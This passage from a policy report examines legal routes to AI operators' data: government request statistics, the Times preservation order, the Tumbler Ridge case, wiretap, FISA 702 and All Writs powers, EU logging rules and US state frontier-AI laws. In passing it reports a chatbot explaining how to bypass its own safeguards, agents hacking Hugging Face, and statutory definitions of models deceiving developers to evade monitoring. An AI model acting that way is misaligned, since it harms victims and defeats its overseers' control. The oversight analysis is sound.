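| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details only | 57 | 224 | 620 |
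| Chats and files | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 71 | 309 | 794 |

The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Requests have grown about elevenfold in eighteen months, but remain few for a service that had 800 million weekly users in late 2025. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content, covering 84 accounts. National-security demands are counted separately, and the government lets companies publish only a range. OpenAI's range for that half-year was 0 to 249.

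Anthropic received far fewer requests. It got none in the first half of 2025, then 20 for account details and two for content in the second half. It provided data in nine of the 22 cases. The counts measure what governments ask for and are little help in judging whether the requests were justified.

### The lawsuit that stopped deletion

A private lawsuit has affected many more conversations than all these police requests. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. Its lawyers wanted users' chats as evidence, hoping to find people using ChatGPT to get around the paywall.

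OpenAI normally erases a chat within about 30 days after the user deletes it. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence in the case, ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Suppose a user discussed an illness with ChatGPT and deleted the chat on 1 June. OpenAI would normally have erased the text by early July, but because of the order it still had a copy in the autumn, even though the user had no part in the lawsuit and had done nothing to attract attention. The company's duty to keep new chats ended in late September.

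A preservation order does not itself let anyone read the logs. But once the records exist, investigators in an unrelated case can seek a warrant for them, and a thief or dishonest employee has more to steal. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes keeping the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open, but users had no way to check this.

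The newspaper also demanded access to 1.4 billion chats, and later reduced this to a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded business and API customers. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats that might contain text from *Times* articles. The newspaper refused, and argued that another AI company had already agreed to supply 5 million chats in a different case.

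Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample, and on 5 January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. Before handing it over, OpenAI removes names, passwords and other identifying details, and the newspaper's lawyers and consultants may not publish what they read. These limits reduce the harm to users, but people often describe their circumstances in enough detail for an acquaintance to recognise them.

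### Disclosure without an order: Tumbler Ridge

A company may also go to the police on its own initiative. The Stored Communications Act allows a provider to disclose messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. The Act doesn't require disclosure, so the company decides which threats to report.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then committed suicide. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". The Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had banned the account and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). It decided not to tell them because its rules required "an imminent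 and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted by Seek Your Sounds. The company also argued that reporting too readily can cause distress, for example when police turn up at somebody's home.

The ban had little effect, because the shooter opened a second account. OpenAI told Canada's AI minister, in a letter described by CP24 (2026), that it discovered the second account only after the RCMP published the shooter's name. OpenAI representatives met British Columbia officials at a prearranged meeting the day after the shooting and did not mention the account. They asked the province for an RCMP contact a day later.

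In the letter, OpenAI listed changes it was making and wrote that under the new rules it would have informed the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town. It is much less clear whether a report in June would have prevented the shooting, since the police would have needed to find enough in the chats to act on eight months before it happened. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine AI's role, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

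OpenAI now reports users often. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, compared with the 146 demands for content it received from governments in the whole first half of the year. Two arrests in September followed such reports, one of a former Goldman Sachs analyst accused of threatening to kill an ex-girlfriend (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026)) and the other of a man in Brazil who had written about killing his eight-year-old son (Küstür's *ChatGPT mesajları sonrası OpenAI FBI’ı devreye soktu* (2026)).

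No company could report every user it bans to the police. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all kinds of violations. Any company therefore needs a threshold for reporting, and lowering it will send police to more people who were writing fiction or venting anger. A judge reviews a warrant application before approving it, but a company can refer a user to the police without outside review.

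In an emergency, police can also ask OpenAI for data without an order, but they must explain why they have no time to obtain one and how the data would avert the danger. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received in the second half of 2025. It has not explained why it disclosed nothing for the other nine, so the figure could reflect weak requests or excessive caution by OpenAI.

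The public may learn more about ChatGPT than about the shooter from the Tumbler Ridge logs. Survivors, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence, and Judge Corley called ChatGPT's responses "a central issue". *Mother Jones* magazine reported that the chatbot had explained how to get round its own safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. On 3 December the judge ordered OpenAI to release the logs on 8 December, apart from conversations about weapons and explosives. The release, ten months after the shooting, will allow outsiders to judge how the model behaved.

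### Demands for the company's own records

A regulator assessing an AI system's safety may learn more from the company's internal documents than from users' chats. On 1 October 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigative subpoena to OpenAI. It seeks details of how secure OpenAI's models are and what risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta's office had opened its investigation in September, after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

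The Stored Communications Act protects customers' messages but does not restrict access to a company's own test results, incident reports or emails. A subpoena for such documents can therefore reveal what a monitor detected and what managers did about the alerts, without exposing millions of users. But the company does the searching, so Bonta's office would struggle to notice a missing log. Homeland Security would have the same difficulty noticing anything missing from the spreadsheet that OpenAI gave it.

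### What was never recorded

A legal order for existing records can obtain only what the operator has kept. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports a discussion among technology companies and rights groups in which Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist, said that a government's access depends on what data a company collects, how long it keeps the data and whether it can link the data to a user. Google changed how it stores location history so that it could no longer answer location warrants. AI companies could do something similar with chats. OpenAI plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages on the user's device so that its own staff cannot read them, except possibly in cases of serious misuse.

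Agents may increase the amount of private data that investigators can obtain with a warrant. An agent connected to somebody's email and browser can collect private messages, screenshots and passwords, and investigators can use a warrant to get any of these that the operator stores.

If a customer has a no-retention contract, investigators might get the customer's name and billing records from the developer but no conversations. The 2025 preservation order did not affect API customers with such contracts, because OpenAI had no stored conversations of theirs to preserve. If somebody runs an open-weight model privately, police would have to find the computer, and its owner may not have kept a log. To capture conversations that an operator does not store, investigators would need a different kind of order that makes the operator intercept traffic or start recording it.

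## Legal orders to install monitoring

The United States and Britain have several legal powers that could make an operator copy future traffic or build a way for the authorities to copy it. Legislators wrote these powers with telephones, email and factories in mind. No order under them to put a monitor on an AI service is publicly known, although secrecy rules could hide one.

| Power | What the authorities must show | Secrecy | Known use on an AI service |
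|---|---|---|---|
| US wiretap order | Probable cause of a serious crime, and that ordinary methods would not work | Company must stay silent; the target normally learns within 90 days of the end | None |
| US pen-register order | A government lawyer certifies that the data is relevant to a criminal investigation | Sealed until a judge decides otherwise | None |
| Section 702 directive (US) | The target is a foreigner believed to be abroad; a court approves the general procedures once a year | Classified | None |
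| All Writs Act order (US) | The help is necessary, and the burden on the company is reasonable | No rule of its own; a judge may seal it | None |
| UK technical capability notice | A minister finds it necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner agrees | Company may not reveal it without permission | None |
| Defense Production Act order (US) | The President finds it necessary or appropriate for national defence | No rule of its own | Threatened against Anthropic in February 2026 |

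The first five exist to investigate people, so a regulator would have trouble using them if it suspected that a model was misbehaving but did not suspect any person of a crime or of working for a foreign power.

### Wiretaps and pen registers

Under the Wiretap Act of 1968, which Congress extended to electronic messages in 1986, a judge can order a company to copy a suspect's communications in transit. Investigators must show that the tap will probably capture messages about a particular crime. They must also show that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or are too dangerous. An order lasts up to 30 days, and a judge can renew it.

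Suppose a suspected fraudster uses a chatbot under a no-retention contract. A search warrant would obtain no chats, but a wiretap order could make the operator send investigators a copy of each prompt and answer from that account. This would need little new engineering because the operator already has the text in readable form while the model processes it. If the suspect uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the order would have to go to AWS, because Anthropic does not receive the content.

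The doubt over whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots matters less here, because the Wiretap Act applies to electronic communications in general. An order under the Wiretap Act can require help from a provider or a "landlord, custodian or other person". The Act is weak as a tool for monitoring AI because the crime must be an individual's. If an agent broke into a computer without being told to, investigators would need evidence against a person before they could tap the agent's traffic.

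The Act also requires that the company's help cause "a minimum of interference" with its service. In 2003 a federal appeals court applied this requirement to a roadside-assistance system that the FBI was using to listen to conversations inside a car. Listening disabled the emergency service the customer was paying for, so the court held that investigators could not compel the company's help. Copying a chatbot's traffic would probably meet the requirement, but delaying an agent's actions while an official checked them probably would not. The Act therefore fits passive monitors much better than interposing ones.

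A pen register records who communicates with whom and when, but not what they say. A judge must approve an application if a government lawyer certifies that the information is relevant, and the order lasts up to 60 days. For an AI account, a pen register could show when the user connected and from which internet addresses. It might reveal more if it recorded the size and timing of encrypted messages, since McDonald and Bar Or showed that these can sometimes reveal a conversation's topic. The law bars pen registers from collecting content, but courts have not settled whether a topic inferred from message sizes counts as content.

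A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires phone companies to design their networks so that wiretaps will work. It exempts "information services", a category that probably includes chatbots. If so, an AI company has no general duty under that law to make its service easy to wiretap, though it would still have to help with an individual wiretap.

### Lavabit and the master key

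In June 2013 the FBI obtained a pen-register order against Lavabit, a small encrypted email company in Texas, for data about a single account. A redaction error later revealed that the account belonged to Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who had leaked secret surveillance documents. Lavabit encrypted its connections, so the FBI's device could not pick out the account's data without the company's private keys, which protected the traffic of about 400,000 users.

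Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered to write software for $2,000 that would collect the data on the one account. The government refused, partly because it wanted the data as it arrived and did not want to depend on Levison to collect it. Of the four monitoring rights, the FBI wanted the rights to install the monitor, verify it and read its output. A judge ordered Levison to hand over the keys. Levison first supplied them as 11 pages of nearly unreadable type, and the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day. Levison then handed over usable keys and closed the company on 8 August.

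An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014 because Levison had not properly raised his main objections in the lower court. The court did not decide whether a pen-register order can require a company to hand over its master keys, so the case is a weak guide to what the law allows. The case does show that an operator can end monitoring by shutting down the service. A large AI company is unlikely to do that, but a small company or a volunteer who hosts a model might.

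AI companies also encrypt their traffic, but investigators would gain less from their keys today. Modern connections generate fresh temporary keys for each session, so a company's permanent key cannot decrypt recorded traffic. Asking for a copy of the traffic from inside the operator's servers would be more useful and would expose fewer people.

### Directives under Section 702

Intelligence agencies have a broader power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. It lets them collect the communications of foreigners abroad from companies in the United States, without a separate court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the procedure:

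1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, how the agencies will choose targets and handle the data.
2. The court approves these procedures for up to a year.
3. The government sends directives to "electronic communication service providers", which must help.
4. A provider can ask the court to change or cancel a directive.

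The court does not approve individual targets. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 89,138 in 2013. In the most common form of collection, the government gives a company a target's email address or a similar identifier and receives the communications to and from it, according to *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026). Goitein works at the Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy group that wants to restrict the law.

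A foreigner's chatbot account also has an email address, so the same method would work on it. The agencies are not allowed to target Americans or anyone in the United States, but they also obtain the messages of Americans who are in contact with a target. The FBI reported searching the collected data for Americans' communications 7,413 times in 2025, and it does not need a warrant for these searches.

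Whether an AI company counts as a provider may depend on the product. The law firm ZwillGen (2023) notes that the court examined one company's services individually when deciding whether a directive was valid. A company might therefore be a provider when it runs a chatbot that stores users' conversations, but not when it performs another task for a business customer. Published figures do little to settle the question, because OpenAI's range for national-security demands does not show how many, if any, came under Section 702.

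### The dispute over data centres

A company that only owned the building or the machines was harder to compel under the original law. In 2022 the government sent one such company a directive to "immediately provide the Government with all information, facilities, or assistance necessary", as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The company objected, and Judge Rudolph Contreras ruled that its service did not make it a provider. The government appealed and lost, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order and Related 2023 Opinion*. The published rulings omit the type of service, but *The New York Times* reported in April 2024 that the case concerned a data centre for cloud computing. Goitein points out that senators with access to the secret rulings confirmed or implied this during debate.

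Congress responded that month by widening the definition of a provider to include any service provider with access to "equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. The law exempts hotels and similar public accommodation, homes, community facilities and restaurants. An earlier draft without these exemptions would have covered even companies that clean data centres and offices, according to ZwillGen.

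The change matters for AI because the company running a model may not control the building that houses its servers. Suppose a foreign company rents space in an American data centre and runs a model there on its own servers. The company may ignore a US directive. The data-centre owner has no passwords for the servers, but it controls the building, the power and often the network cables, and the wider definition lets the government direct the owner to help.

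Critics warn that the National Security Agency (NSA) could also collect the communications of everyone else in the building. The Brennan Center argues that most businesses covered by the new wording could not separate one customer's messages from the rest, as an email company can. They would have to give the NSA access to the equipment itself and trust it to keep only the foreign targets' communications. The Congressional Research Service also reports the opposing view, that the change is modest because a company must still be able to obtain foreigners' communications before it can receive a directive.

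Because of encryption, a tap on the cable into a rented server collects mostly unreadable traffic, and the data-centre owner has no key to decrypt it. A cloud company that manages the layer beneath its tenants' virtual machines may be able to see much more by copying the memory in which a model's prompts and answers appear as readable text.

In a letter that accompanies Garland (2024), the Justice Department committed to applying the new definition only to the type of provider in the court case. It described the number of such companies as "extremely small" and offered Congress a report every six months. Merrick Garland, then Attorney General, endorsed the letter. The commitment was a policy, not a legal limit, so a later administration could drop it, as critics told The Intercept (2024).

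Congress has not turned the promise into law. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted 17–0 in May 2024 to do so, according to The Record's *Senate Intel Committee approves changes narrowing scope of Section 702 surveillance law*. The text, which Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified* reproduces, would have limited directives under the new wording to "the type of service at issue" in the two secret rulings, so a company without access to those rulings would have struggled to judge whether a directive was lawful. The measure failed in December 2024, and Goitein testified in January 2026 that the broad definition was still in force.

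### A lapsed law that still operates

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on a long-term renewal. But the surveillance court had reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March, and the lapse did not cancel it. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

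The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives remain in effect until they expire, that companies that obey them keep their protection from lawsuits, and that the court can still hold a company in contempt for refusing. The court reached a similar conclusion about an earlier surveillance law that expired in 2008. A company that refuses also risks large fines, according to *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that opposes renewal without reform.

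Section 702 was still lapsed in early December 2026. Its supporters wanted Congress to renew it before the Democratic-controlled Congress took office, possibly through the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that a version passed in 2027 would be "very different". Starks (2026), in *Don't put Section 702 spying law renewal in defense bill*, reported that 27 civil-liberties groups opposed using the defence bill and wanted a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November. One bill, S. 4082, would extend Section 702 by four years and repeal the 2024 definition.

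If Congress does nothing before the certification expires, the agencies will generally have to seek a court order for each target under the original part of FISA. They would need probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which is much harder to show than that someone is a foreigner abroad, so they could watch far fewer people. But these individual orders can already require a landlord or custodian to help, so they could still require help from data-centre owners.

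### Apple, the FBI and the All Writs Act

Existing surveillance laws often leave gaps, and prosecutors have tried to fill them with the All Writs Act of 1789. The act lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a court could use the act to make a phone company help the FBI install pen registers on the lines of suspected gamblers. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much the order would burden it and whether the FBI could manage without its help. It also noted that the company already used similar devices to check bills and detect fraud.

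That last point could count against AI companies. A developer that already runs classifiers on all its traffic would struggle to argue that adding a rule for one account would be a heavy burden. But the Act only fills gaps left by other statutes, so a court should not use it to order live copying of a suspect's chats without the showing that the Wiretap Act requires.

The best-known test of the All Writs Act concerned a locked iPhone used by Syed Rizwan Farook and owned by his employer. Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a version of its operating system that would let the FBI try passcodes without delays and without the phone erasing its data. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It objected that Congress had never given courts this power,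 that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech, and that others would demand or steal the software.

The government replied that Apple was closely connected to the phone, because the phone would accept only system software that Apple had signed. That month, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drug case, finding that Congress had considered imposing such duties and chosen not to. The San Bernardino case ended in March, when the FBI got into the phone with an outside party's help and withdrew its request. No appeals court ruled on the question.

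Judges therefore have a clear precedent for requiring a company to give modest help with equipment it already uses, but no precedent from a higher court for requiring it to create software that weakens its own product. Ordering a company to add an account to an existing AI monitor resembles requiring modest help. Ordering OpenAI to read text handled by its Private Safety Processing is more like requiring new software, because the text stays on the customer's infrastructure and OpenAI would have to redesign the system to read it without the customer's help.

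### Britain's technical capability notices

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, British ministers can give a telecommunications company a technical capability notice, which obliges it to maintain the ability to carry out future surveillance warrants, even if that means redesigning its service. This can include the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied. The authorities still need a warrant to read messages. The company can ask for a review of the notice. A 2024 amendment also lets ministers require companies to warn them before changing a service in ways that would make surveillance harder.

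The Act's definition of telecommunications services includes services that help people create, manage or store communications sent over a network, so it could well cover a chatbot. If it does, a notice could require the chatbot's operator to keep a way of copying an account's conversations, even if the operator wanted to encrypt them on the user's device. Such a notice could not easily require general safety monitoring, because its purpose must be to ensure that warrants can be carried out.

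In January 2025 the British government reportedly gave Apple a notice requiring access to backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts them with keys Apple does not have. *The Washington Post* reported the notice in February, but Apple could not legally confirm it. Later that month, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. It says it has never built a back door into its products. It also challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret.

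Britain's original demand alarmed American officials because it could have reached people in other countries. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it after pressure from Washington. In October the *Financial Times* reported that ministers had issued a second notice, which covered only British users' data.

Apple avoided building a back door by withdrawing the feature from Britain, but this still gave the authorities some of what they wanted. Apple can decrypt the backups of British users who don't have the feature, and investigators can seek those backups with a warrant. An AI company that received a similar notice might also keep its private version out of Britain. Britons would then have to choose between a service that can be monitored and an open-weight model on their own machines.

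### The Defense Production Act threat

The Defense Production Act of 1950, an industrial law with no special connection to surveillance, lets the President require companies to accept national defence contracts and fulfil them before other orders. The President does not need a judge's approval beforehand, and a company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the company's limits on its use. Such an order would have removed controls on an AI system rather than added a monitor.

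The government could in principle use the same power in the other direction, to order a developer to supply a monitored version of its model or to give priority to a contract for monitoring software. The law is much clearer about products that already exist. The Commerce Department's regulations generally let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell a version of Claude without its two remaining prohibitions, and the government could have answered that it wanted the same model under different terms.

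No court resolved this, because Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. The two measures are hard to reconcile, since one treats a product as essential to national defence and the other as too dangerous to buy. An operator facing both threats might still comply before a court decided whether either was lawful.

### Whom an order can reach

Authorities can use all these powers only if they can identify a person or company, have legal power over it, and demand something it is technically able to do. OpenAI meets these conditions for ChatGPT in the United States, but an anonymous group that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware abroad may meet none of them.

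When investigators can't reach the operator, they can look for someone else the system depends on. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, and the hospital's logs contain an internet address that belongs to an American cloud company. Investigators can subpoena the company for the name and payment details of the customer who rented the machine at that address. If those details are false, a judge can still order the company to copy the machine's traffic, because the order depends on the company's identity, not the customer's.

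| Addressee | What an order could obtain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Prompts, answers and tool calls, from inside the system | May be anonymous, abroad or itself the suspect |
| Cloud host | Traffic, chip counters, billing records, possibly a copy of the machine's memory | Encryption, or hardware that hides a tenant's memory from the host |
| Data-centre owner | Physical access to machines and cables | Usually has no passwords or keys |
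| Internet provider | Times, sizes and destinations of messages | Cannot read encrypted text |
| Chip seller | Sales records; possibly new software for the chip | Usually has no access to a chip after selling it |

A court order may not reach a host company based in another country. American courts can often compel an American cloud company even when its machines are in Frankfurt, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 confirms that such companies must hand over stored data they control wherever they keep it. But if the same group rented machines from a Chinese company in China, American investigators would depend on Chinese cooperation. Some allies have made cross-border orders easier for each other. Under a US-UK agreement in force since October 2022, British authorities can send certain orders, including interception orders, directly to American companies, as long as the orders do not target people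 in the United States.

The chip seller is the least promising recipient of an order. Its sales records may identify a buyer, although resales can make the chips hard to trace. Installing a monitor would require new firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. Nvidia's data-centre chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so a court could in theory ask Nvidia for a version that records what a chip is doing, much as the FBI asked Apple for a modified operating system. But the owner would have to install it, and an owner with something to hide could keep the old version. A government has more influence over chips the seller has not yet sold, because it can make monitoring features a condition of an export licence.

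### Rules on identifying cloud customers

These substitutes work better if the host knows who its customers are. Banks must check their customers' identities, and the US government has tried to create a similar duty for cloud companies. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for companies that rent out computing power. The Department's proposal, published in January 2024, would have required American cloud companies and the foreign resellers of their services to verify foreign customers' identities and record their names, addresses, payment sources and IP addresses.

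The proposal would also have required cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. This requirement relied on an order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The 2021 order remained in force, but the Commerce Department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. Without one, American cloud companies have no general duty to verify who rents their machines, though sanctions and export controls give them strong reasons to check some customers.

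Even a final rule would leave gaps. The reporting duty applied to training, but the agent that attacked the hospital was running a finished model, which may need only one rented machine. Criminals can also use a stolen account, and then the host's records would contain the account owner's name instead of theirs. Investigators could still order the host to copy the traffic, but they would have to do so before the criminals moved to another account.

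## Laws that require operators to monitor and report

Most of the orders described so far start with a particular case, such as a suspect, a lawsuit or a locked phone. A standing duty applies to every company within a law's scope, even if nobody suspects the company of anything. The European Union, three American states and China all impose such duties on AI companies. The EU and China regulate companies that supply or run an AI system, while the American states regulate the developer of a very large model, even if another company operates it.

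### Logs and incident reports in the EU

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies its logging rules only to "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, biometrics and migration, and systems that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to start in August 2026, but amendments in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027. The rules for systems inside products now start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, cite late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states.

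If a hospital uses a software company's system to rank job applicants, the Act calls the software company the provider and the hospital the deployer. Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after sale and monitor its operation. For most systems the Act does not define these events any further, so a log might contain the time and the ranking but not the text of the application. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in a crowd. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result.

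The software company must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless data-protection law or another law sets a different period (the text is in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The hospital has the same minimum for its own logs, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. If the hospital runs the system on its own servers, the software company may have no logs to keep. An applicant who first complains eight months after a rejection may find that both have deleted the record. During an official inquiry, the software company must give the authorities access to its logs, as datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* explains.

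Besides the logs, the provider needs a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use, and the deployer must monitor the system and stop using it if it appears to present a serious risk. A provider that learns of a serious incident must normally report it to the national authority within 15 days. Sidhu and colleagues give shorter limits of 10 days after a death and 2 days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They note that the definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened. If an engineer stops a faulty system seconds before it cuts off a town's electricity, the provider probably does not have to report the event.

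EU product-safety law lets national inspectors demand documents and visit companies unannounced, and the AI Act extends those powers to AI systems. Inspectors can also make some of these checks remotely. But the Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it would not have covered either of the Pentagon's deployments even in Europe. Its logging rules also do not apply to a general chatbot unless someone puts it to a high-risk use, so the Act does not require OpenAI to keep six months of ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

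### The Commission's access to general-purpose models

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act*). Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports, for example five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights.

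The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and information from the developer. If the answers are inadequate, or if it is investigating a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. The developer must then provide access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can go on to require the developer to change or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

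An API lets an expert send a model test questions, but it does not show what the public is asking or whether the developer's monitors catch misuse. "Other technical means" might include live alerts or logs, though the Act does not specify this. As written, the power looks better suited to testing a model than to monitoring one in use.

The 2026 amendments made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. It has the same role for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For all these systems, it can request information, inspect premises and impose fines. ChatGPT should generally fall under the Office's supervision, since OpenAI makes both the model and the app, but a bank that builds its own assistant on OpenAI's API stays under national supervision. If a national authority asks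 the Office to act, the Office can take up to four months to say whether it will.

Models used only inside a company mostly fall outside these rules. The original Act's recitals exclude a developer's own model if the developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory could therefore run its strongest model on its own research for months without having to report on it to the AI Office.

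### California, New York and Illinois

Some American states have tried to cover internal use in their laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the template they share. The laws apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and place the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

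These laws do not cover a company just because it runs such a model. If criminals misuse Claude through Amazon Bedrock, AWS may have the conversations, but Anthropic, which does not receive them, has the duty to report an incident.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
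| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In Illinois this duty starts in 2028. The framework has to explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, but none of the laws prescribes a monitor or makes the developer keep users' chats. The laws' five-year retention rule covers information that the developer has blacked out of its published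 documents. The states can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which makes a published promise to monitor enforceable but also gives developers a reason to promise little.

The three laws share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out in four parts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
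- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception, outside a test, to get round its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The last part does not require any harm, so it covers some near misses that the EU's definition excludes. But if an agent broke into another company's servers and did $50 million of damage without injuring anyone, the developer would probably not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

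Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months. Their frameworks must also address the possibility that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use. This gives the states information about unreleased models that the EU may never receive. The developer still writes both the assessment and the summary, and the state has no automatic right to the logs they are based on.

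Few people are allowed to read these submissions. In New York, only authorised staff have access to the internal-use summaries, although the office may pass them to other government bodies (New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026)). California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California's legislators and governor can receive them, though trade secrets may be removed (CalMatters, 2025). The public will get anonymised annual reports, starting in California in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029.

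None of the three laws lets officials enter a developer's premises or inspect its systems. State attorneys general can use their general investigative powers, as Bonta did when he subpoenaed OpenAI. New York's office can also write rules that require more information, including information after an incident, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

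### Illinois's private auditors

Illinois uses private auditors instead of officials. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. California dropped an audit requirement that was in an earlier draft of its law. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, that requirement would have started in 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the business.

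From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year and provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

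The audit covers the part of the Act on frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report incidents is in a different part. An auditor would therefore check whether the developer follows its own procedures for identifying incidents, but would not have to check that it reported every incident it found. The state is entitled only to a redacted copy of the result. Even so, an auditor who asks to see the monitors working could discover that the developer has switched one off, which nobody could learn from a published framework.

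### A federal framework without a public text

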